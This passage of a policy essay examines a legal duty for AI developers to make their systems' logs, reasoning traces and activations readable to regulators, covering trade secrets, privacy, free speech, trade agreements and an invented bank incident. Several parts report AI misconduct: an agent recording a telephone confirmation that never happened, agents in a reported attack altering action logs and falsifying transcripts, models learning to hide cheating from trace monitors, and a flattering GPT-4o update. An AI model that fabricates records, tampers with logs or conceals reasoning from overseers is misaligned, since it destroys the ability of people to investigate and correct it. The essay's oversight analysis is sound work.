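OpenAI's cooperation after the Hugging Face attack counts against the third premise. It showed outside researchers raw reasoning traces and let them interview nine of its staff, though no law required this and OpenAI set the terms. In the copyright litigation, however, it told the news publishers that it had no documentation explaining all its log fields. A company helps researchers it has invited more readily than opponents who want damages, and it is likely to treat a regulator that can impose fines more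 like those opponents.

Developers also differ in how willingly they disclose information. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 2013, has required companies that offer generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. Since one leading developer sued over having to publish a summary, regulators can't expect every developer to volunteer its field codes and tools.

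A duty to decode could reduce the help that developers give voluntarily, because their lawyers may advise them to supply only the legal minimum. Regulators could counter this by lowering fines for developers that give extra help. A duty would also benefit cooperative developers, because their competitors would have to bear the same costs.

### Trade secrets

The fourth premise is the most contested, and developers' first objection is likely to be about trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets.

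Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Congress later let EPA publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court decided whether this was a taking by looking at what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 1972 the law promised no confidentiality, so there was no taking.
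- From October 1972 to September 1978 it guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978 it stated in advance how EPA could use the data, so there was no taking.

A legislature that wants a duty to decode should therefore specify in advance what developers must supply and who may see it. Jones Walker points out that developers of systems released before AB 2013 had no warning of its requirements. Monsanto lost its claim over even its oldest data, but partly because the government had long regulated pesticides, and it has not long regulated AI. A duty covering only records made after the law passed would avoid most of this problem.

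A developer could also argue that Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell a hazardous product, while American law doesn't formally require a license for a chatbot. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Monsanto* reasoning to raisin growers because selling raisins isn't a special government benefit. A court might or might not treat selling AI models as such a benefit.

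The better answer is that competitors gain nothing if a regulator reads the bank's list of codes and keeps it confidential. The Court explained in *Monsanto* that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. The Court also found that the lower court was wrong to block the pesticide law, because Monsanto could seek compensation instead. A developer that proved a taking by the federal government would therefore normally get money rather than an exemption from the duty.

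xAI made a takings argument against AB 2013, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, found that it was unlikely to succeed as xAI had presented it. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", but criticizing xAI's claims as too general and abstract. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he also said that xAI had not shown its data or methods to be uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'. This was an early ruling, and the lawsuit continues. But AB 2013 requires publication, which threatens a secret far more than confidential supply to a regulator does.

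European law already uses confidential disclosure to handle claims of trade secrecy. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

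The judgment was about a customer's rights rather than a regulator's powers, but the Court treated the authority as a safe recipient for secrets. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that a regulator must not see them. The Trade Secrets Directive also allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities in the public interest. Söderlund uses the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's term "qualified transparency" for this kind of arrangement, in which an expert body sees everything relevant but must keep it confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes that duty of confidentiality on the Act's enforcers.

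The Court also held that giving a customer a complex formula is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. An expert regulator, by contrast, has to check the explanation as well as understand it.

### Theft and privacy

Every copy of a sensitive file is another chance for someone to steal it. Suppose each place that stores a model's weights has an independent 1% chance of a theft each year. If ten national regulators keep copies as well as the developer, the annual chance of at least one theft rises from 1% to about 10%. The true figures are unknown, and a regulator may be less secure than a leading AI company.

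This is a strong objection to handing over weights or a translator built from them, but not to handing over a list of field codes. Experts can use the more dangerous tools on the developer's premises. An expert's login could still be stolen, so the developer should be able to require experts to pass the same security checks as its own staff.

Privacy objections mainly concern the records. The bank's list of codes contains nothing about its customers, but decoding the log reveals what they said about their money. The regulator should therefore normally ask the company to decrypt only the relevant entries, and let the company keep the key. If the regulator needs a large sample, removing names will protect some people but can make the record unusable, as the billions of redactions in the ChatGPT logs showed. The Dun & Bradstreet case offers a better approach, in which a court or authority can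 look at other people's data before deciding whether anyone else needs to see it.

Interpretability tools raise a less familiar privacy problem, because translated activations might indicate that a model had guessed at a bank customer's illness, religion or immigration status. Translated activations suggested, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken a user for a Russian speaker. Such a guess could be wrong, or the translation could describe a guess the model never made. Regulators should therefore limit translations to the parts of a conversation they are investigating, and should not treat the contents as facts about the customer.

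### Compelled speech and self-incrimination

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. xAI argues that AB 2013 violates its free-speech rights, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Bernal rejected this argument at the same early stage, partly because the summaries could help people decide whether to trust a model. Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) calls the law modest on its face but says the lawsuit is worth following because xAI's complaint previews constitutional arguments.

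The outcome may depend on the kind of speech involved. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. xAI has taken its case to a federal appeals court, where a brief supporting the law in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) argues that the *Zauderer* test should apply to training data summaries.

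A duty to decode would do well under that test. "K2 means customer confirmed by telephone" is a fact about a product, and the bank would tell it to a regulator, not the public. A duty to give opinions is more vulnerable to challenge. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar objection if it had to publish its view of whether its model had been deceptive. If it supplied the codes and the tokenizer instead, the regulator could form its own view.

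Self-incrimination is a weaker objection, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against it covers people and not companies, as the Supreme Court established in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if doing so would incriminate the employee personally. EU law gives companies slightly more protection. Under the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the Commission can't force a company to admit that it broke competition law, but can make it answer factual questions and produce documents.

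Employees keep their own privilege against self-incrimination when they testify. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a union official could refuse to testify about where missing union records were, because his answers might incriminate him. The engineer who knows what `rlx_hold` means could presumably refuse to explain it on the same ground, and the bank would then have to find someone else who knew. The bank would avoid this problem if the law had required a written list of codes before anyone had reason to fear prosecution.

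### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements restrict some duties to decode, especially where the developer is foreign. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in the text published by the International Trade Administration (2023), bars each member country from requiring access to the source code of software from another member as a condition of its import, distribution, sale or use. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code". It would limit what Canada could demand from OpenAI, a US company, but would not limit what the United States could demand.

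The article doesn't prevent a regulator or court from requiring a company to preserve source code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator must have safeguards against unauthorized disclosure, and a footnote preserves the code's status as a trade secret. A Canadian regulator investigating an attack by AI agents could therefore demand the source code of the agents' scaffolding. But a Canadian law requiring every American developer to deposit that code before selling its product would probably violate the agreement.

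Most of the means to decode aren't source code. A list of field codes is a set of definitions, and weights are numbers produced by training. A developer could still argue that the clause covers them. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change to the agreement. The United States declined to extend USMCA in July 2026 (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026). The agreement remains in force until 2036 but will now be reviewed yearly (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026), so the three governments will have several chances to clarify the clause.

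Newer agreements vary widely. The British–Indian agreement, published in the UK government's *UK India CETA chapter 12 digital trade*, is the most helpful to regulators. Its ban covers an algorithm embedded in source code, but a footnote excludes the same algorithm expressed "in any other form, including in prose". Either government can therefore demand a written description of how a program works. The exceptions also cover bodies that check whether products meet official standards, often before the products go on sale.

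Kushe (2026) writes in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* that the agreement lacks both the footnote on prose and any mention of algorithmic accountability. She argues that its exceptions for investigations and inspections apply only once a case exists, so India can't use them for routine audits or pre-release tests. That may be too pessimistic, since "inspection" and "examination" can describe routine checks. She also objects that the agreement doesn't require companies to preserve logs, but the ban covers only source code, so India could require this under its own law.

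The *United States of America–Argentine Republic Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* has the strictest wording. The two countries signed it on 5 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment (ARTI) signed*. It prohibits Argentina from requiring American companies to provide source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business, and its exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms. An American developer could therefore argue that its interpretability tool is proprietary knowledge and that no exception applies. Argentina could answer that a demand in one investigation isn't a condition for doing business, but a routine duty to supply format documents would still risk breaching the agreement.

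The Argentine agreement goes against the shift away from broad bans reported in *Shaping source code provision in DEFA* (2025), a policy brief from ERIA, an economic research institute for Southeast and East Asia. *AI governance and future digital trade policy*, a policy brief from the University of Oxford, recommends removing these clauses or revising them to allow for AI regulation. Revision seems sufficient, since the British–Indian footnotes protect most of what a regulator needs while still preventing governments from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of market access.

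### Whether the duty would discourage useful tools

If a company must hand over any tool it has for reading its records, it may decide not to build one. Suppose an interpretability tool would cost a developer $3 million and save it $5 million by finding faults early, so the developer would build it. If the law lets regulators use the tool, and the developer expects this to cost another $3 million in fines and lawsuits, building it would lose the developer $1 million. The regulator would then get no tool, and the developer would understand its own model less well than it would have without the law.

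Crash recorders provide some evidence on how serious this problem is. Carmakers could avoid the duty to put a reading tool on sale by leaving the recorder out, but they evidently found recorders useful enough to accept the duty. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because interpretability tools cost more and may reveal more embarrassing things. But Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its products and would lose a great deal by giving them up.

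A duty to remain readable changes the incentive by legally requiring developers to keep their records understandable to a competent outsider and penalizing those that don't. In the example, building the tool would leave the developer $1 million worse off, but a $4 million penalty for unreadable records would make building it the cheaper choice.

This duty works well for event logs, because the bank can write down its codes when it creates them, and an outsider can check that record by using it to read a few entries. It works badly for activations. No developer could fully comply at present, so the government would have to either excuse every developer or prohibit the models.

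If the law penalized developers for reasoning traces that looked confusing or suspicious, they might train their models to write cleaner ones. Baker and colleagues found that strong pressure of this kind can teach a model to keep cheating without mentioning it in the trace. The duty should therefore require developers to keep the raw trace and the means to decrypt it, but should not set standards for how the model writes.

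For activations, a duty to give access to existing tools is the more realistic choice, despite its effect on incentives. Legislators could reduce that effect by barring regulators from fining a company based only on what its own tool found. Regulators could still use the tool to decide where to look, but would need other evidence, such as the telephone records in the bank's case, to prove a violation.

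## What interpretability access a regulator could practically demand

Even if developers had a duty to decode their systems' records, a regulator would have to specify exactly what it wanted. Suppose the fictional bank replaces its open-weight model with a closed one rented from an invented developer. Over one weekend, the new agent lifts the fraud holds on 212 payments, and thieves receive $3 million of customers' money. The agent enters the code K2, "customer confirmed by telephone", for every payment, but the telephone system has no record of a call for 180 of them.

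The regulator drafts an order to both companies, and this section assumes it can enforce every item. No regulator clearly has that power today, although the EU's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 covers much of what the order requires from the developer. The companies could supply some items within days, and others would require the regulator's experts to work in the developer's building, but nobody can deliver the item the regulator would most like to have.

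### What the companies could supply within days

The delays here are rough estimates. The developer charges the bank by the token, including for reasoning, so its bills provide an independent count.

| Item | What it supplies | Likely delay | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's field codes and the developer's prompt template | Format document | Days, or about two weeks if someone has to write them | An outsider reads 20 random entries using only the documents |
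| Tokenizer for the exact model version | Reading tool | A day | Token counts match the bills |
| Raw reasoning traces | Key, which the developer uses itself | Days, if the bank kept the encrypted copies | Each trace is as long as the bill indicates |
| Timestamps and tool replies | Context for each entry | Days | Compare them with the payment and telephone systems |
| Sworn statement of completeness | List of what exists and what is missing | One to two weeks | Match it against a second set of records |
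| Named engineers | Expertise | Days | Question them separately about the same entries |

The order has to name the company or companies responsible for each item. The bank can explain K2 but not the template. Decrypting the traces requires both companies, because the bank has the encrypted copies and the developer has the key. The bank's new log contains ordinary text, so the regulator can read it without the tokenizer, but will need the tokenizer later to rebuild the exact sequence of numbers the model processed.

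Before it finishes drafting, the regulator should tell both companies to stop deleting records. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. They suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as for financial decisions.

They also want developers to keep the errors a tool returned and details of its state before, during and after the agent used it. Those details matter a great deal in this case because the tool the agent used to look up a customer's calls before lifting a hold was broken that weekend. It returned `ERR 7`, which the bank's documents define as "call records unavailable", 180 times. The agent entered K2 anyway, although the lookup had not shown whether there was a call.

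The statement of completeness should list each kind of record, the dates it covers, and anything the companies have deleted or withheld. It should also identify which copies of the log the agent could have altered. Wijk and colleagues found that during the Hugging Face attack, agents altered some action logs they could reach but apparently did not alter the source of the transcripts.

### What needs the developer's premises

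| Item | What it supplies | Likely delay or cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Working access | Two to four weeks | Compare hashes, or test the model on the logged text |
| Reruns | Working access | Weeks to set up, then about $8,500 of computing | Repeat a sample with the experts' own settings |
| Search of the training data | Working access | Weeks to months | Add examples that the search ought to find |
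| Interpretability tools that staff already use | Reading tool and expertise | Weeks | Test them on planted facts |

The experts first have to make sure they have the right model. If the developer registered a hash of each version's weights, the experts can compare hashes. Otherwise, they can feed the logged conversations into the model and measure the probability it gives to each token the agent wrote. Over enough text, the version that wrote those tokens should usually give them a higher probability than earlier or later versions.

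The computing for reruns is cheap. Running each of the 212 conversations 200 times makes 42,400 runs. At 20,000 tokens a run and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $8,480. Most of the delay comes from building imitation payment and telephone systems, so that the agent doesn't move real money.

Suppose the experts use the original `ERR 7` in half the runs and a plain message that no call took place in the other half. The agent lifts the hold in 91% of the runs with `ERR 7` and 8% of the others. The experts now know that the unclear error message caused most of the lifted holds, and the bank can fix the message that afternoon.

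The experts don't know why the agent treated an error as a confirmation, but its training may contain a clue. They could have a language model go through the agent's practice tasks and flag any in which it recorded a check it had never made and still earned a high score. Finding many such tasks would suggest that training had rewarded the habit, though it wouldn't prove that those tasks caused what happened at the bank.

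### The equal-access rule

Because the regulator can only list tools it has heard of, the order also lets the experts use any record, document or tool that the developer's own employees can use on the same model. Section 202(m) of the Clean Air Act set a similar rule for independent garages, giving them access to the emissions repair information that carmakers gave their dealers.

Anthropic is one of two developers that have recently tried voluntary versions. In October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The access is meant to help evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers received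 company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in certain categories.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors access to "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, including versions of models saved during training, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

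The most relevant agreement for interpretability is with Goodfire, whose researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. It shows that outsiders can do this work inside a leading laboratory. However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

An order could be stricter than either company's terms, and compliance would be fairly easy to check. An employee and one of the regulator's experts could both log in and compare what their accounts can open. The main loophole is that a company could cut off its own staff's access, as OpenAI did with the main model from the Hugging Face attack. The order should therefore cover any access that any employee has had since the day of the incident, and require the developer to restore whatever it has since switched off.

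The rule's more basic limit is that it gives the regulator nothing where the staff can't read the record either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That would be less of a problem for a regulator that doesn't need to publish, but METR's researchers had seen the redacted evidence and were still unsure what it meant.

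Developers can also struggle to explain incidents. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have done harm in combination. A regulator with the same access as OpenAI would have received the same list of possible causes.

### What nobody can deliver yet

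The regulator would like a full account of why the agent entered K2. There are at least two possible explanations: the agent may have misread `ERR 7` as a successful lookup, or it may have recognized that it had no confirmation and entered a false reason to finish the task. A misreading calls for clearer error messages, but a false entry is a much bigger problem because an agent that invents a reason when a tool fails might do so elsewhere in the bank.

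*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls telling such cases apart "model forensics", which it describes as a growing field. It starts from the point that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly worked against its developer, since the reason may have been benign. The reasoning traces might settle the question for some of the 180 payments. If a trace reads "no call record, put K2", misreading is hard to believe, but if it mentions only K2, both explanations are still possible.

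No developer can produce a complete translation of a model's activations, although one would help. An order that demanded one would do harm, because the developer could comply only by inventing a translation or by sending a confident letter that nobody could check. The regulator should instead ask the developer which explanation of the activations it favours, what evidence it has, and what result would change its mind. Its engineers can answer these questions honestly even if they are unsure.

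### Testing a reading tool with planted records

Before relying on any tool, the regulator should measure its fidelity on records whose content the regulator already knows. For the bank's log viewer, the regulator's staff could open test accounts and hold 100 scripted conversations with the agent, some with a real telephone call and some without. The conversations would go through the live system, so the bank couldn't tell their log entries from ordinary ones. An outsider would then read the entries with the viewer, and the regulator would compare the readings with the script.

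If the outsider reads 97 of the 100 correctly, the tool's true accuracy could still be somewhat higher or lower than 97%, because a different 100 entries might have produced a different score. If the true accuracy were 91.5%, the chance of 97 or more correct readings would be only 2.5%. If it were 99.4%, the chance of 97 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The range between those two values is the 95% interval. With 970 correct readings out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to about 96% to 98%.

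The average can hide poor accuracy on the entries that matter. If only ten of the planted entries involved `rlx_hold` and all three errors were among them, the score on those ten would be seven out of ten, with an interval of about 35% to 93%. The regulator should therefore plant many entries of the kind in dispute.

Planted records also help detect missing ones. If the bank's export dropped 5% of entries at random, the chance that all 100 planted entries would appear in it would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The test only shows how the system works now. To check the weekend of the thefts, the regulator would have to match the log against the 212 payments.

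A high score shows that the tool reads records accurately, but a record may be false. In one of the falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found, an agent seemed to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. Even a perfectly accurate tool would have displayed this false output. This fake was easy to spot, but a more careful one might be detectable only by checking another system's records.

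The test is harder to apply to activations. Suppose the developer has a translator that describes activations in words, and the experts want to know whether it can detect that the agent knew there had been no call. They run 100 conversations in which the lookup tool clearly reports no call, and the translator mentions this in 60. They run another 100 in which the tool clearly reports a call, and the translator wrongly mentions that there was no call in 15.

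The translator mentions a missing call four times as often when there was no call, so it is detecting something. But 60% isn't its accuracy, because in the other 40 conversations the translator may have missed what was in the activations, or the model may never have represented the lookup tool's reply there. The experts planted the reply but can't plant the model's internal response to it, so, unlike with a log entry, they don't know the right answer.

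They can get closer by training a copy of the model to have a particular secret and checking whether the translator finds it, as researchers have done with secret words and a hidden motive. This test is worth requiring, but it shows only that the translator can find a secret trained into a copy. That may be easier than finding whatever the original model represented when it read `ERR 7`.

The regulator could therefore rely on the log viewer's readings as evidence if the score on the relevant entries is high enough. The translator's output should only help the experts decide which conversations to rerun.

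### How published proposals compare

The hypothetical order borrows from three proposals with different purposes. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access, including the weights, mainly for audits in general, because an auditor with the weights can attack the model more effectively, train it further and study how it works inside. Developers' recent agreements with assessors provide some of this access, so the argument is now more about who sets the terms.

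Ezell and colleagues started from incidents, so they emphasize records more. They divide causes into problems with the system, problems with its context, and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. Their table of what investigators need lists reasoning traces and the model's responses and actions as helpful for all three, and a user's prompt as helpful only for context. They also want a change log for each model version, so an investigator can see whether a recent update introduced the problem.

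METR's list from July 2026, which The Decoder reported after the Hugging Face attack, covers more of the training process. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and run classifiers over the training data. For deeper investigations it suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

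For the bank, an ablation would mean repeating at least part of the model's training without the suspicious practice tasks. This would be the best test of whether those tasks caused the behaviour, but it would also be the most expensive item in any of the three proposals, so the regulator should save it for a case where many products use the same model.

Neither METR's list, as The Decoder describes it, nor Ezell and colleagues' table includes the developer's own interpretability tools. Omitting them made sense when few developers had useful ones. Now that Anthropic builds monitors from such tools, an order that excluded them would give the regulator fewer tools than the developer's own investigators have.

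### Who would do the reading

*Regulatory Enforcement* (March 2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cited experts who thought that regulators' tools and capacities had not kept pace with AI. One of them, Alex Engler, wrote that many agencies lacked the technical ability to audit AI systems and the authority to make companies keep and hand over their models. Some governments have since built up expertise, and the UK's AI Security Institute now tests unreleased models. But a financial regulator investigating a bank is unlikely to employ anyone who has used an activation translator.

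The staff would be expensive. Apollo is putting six people into OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. At an assumed $25,000 per person per month, that is $600,000 before computing costs. A permanent team of six could do three investigations of that length a year. Hiring them would also be hard, judging by a report Mowshowitz cites that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for over $5 billion.

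The team would also need AI agents to do most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Greenblatt, who did most of their transcript analysis, wrote that the agents he used were about as capable as the ones he was investigating. OpenAI covered that work with free credits, so a regulator needs its own computing budget or a rule that makes the developer pay. The regulator should choose the model that does the reading even if the developer pays.

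A regulator could instead hire outside evaluators such as METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The objection about authority is the strongest, but it applies to the voluntary arrangement. If a regulator hired the same people to carry out its order, the developer couldn't dismiss them. The regulator could also impose the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to accountants, though in such a small field these would rule out many of the best candidates, and the shortage of staff would remain.

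Even a well-staffed team would lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She has attempted such work herself as one of the Hugging Face investigators. Her warning applies most strongly to broad judgments, such as whether a model would undermine human control.

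A regulator whose order covers a single incident can avoid some of this by asking narrower questions. Outsiders with the records can check that the agent lifted 212 holds, that 180 of them had no call, and that the agent rarely lifted a hold when the lookup tool gave a clear answer. A regulator with a small team should begin with those questions and the items the companies can supply within days, then decide whether the remaining uncertainty justifies months of work at the developer's offices.
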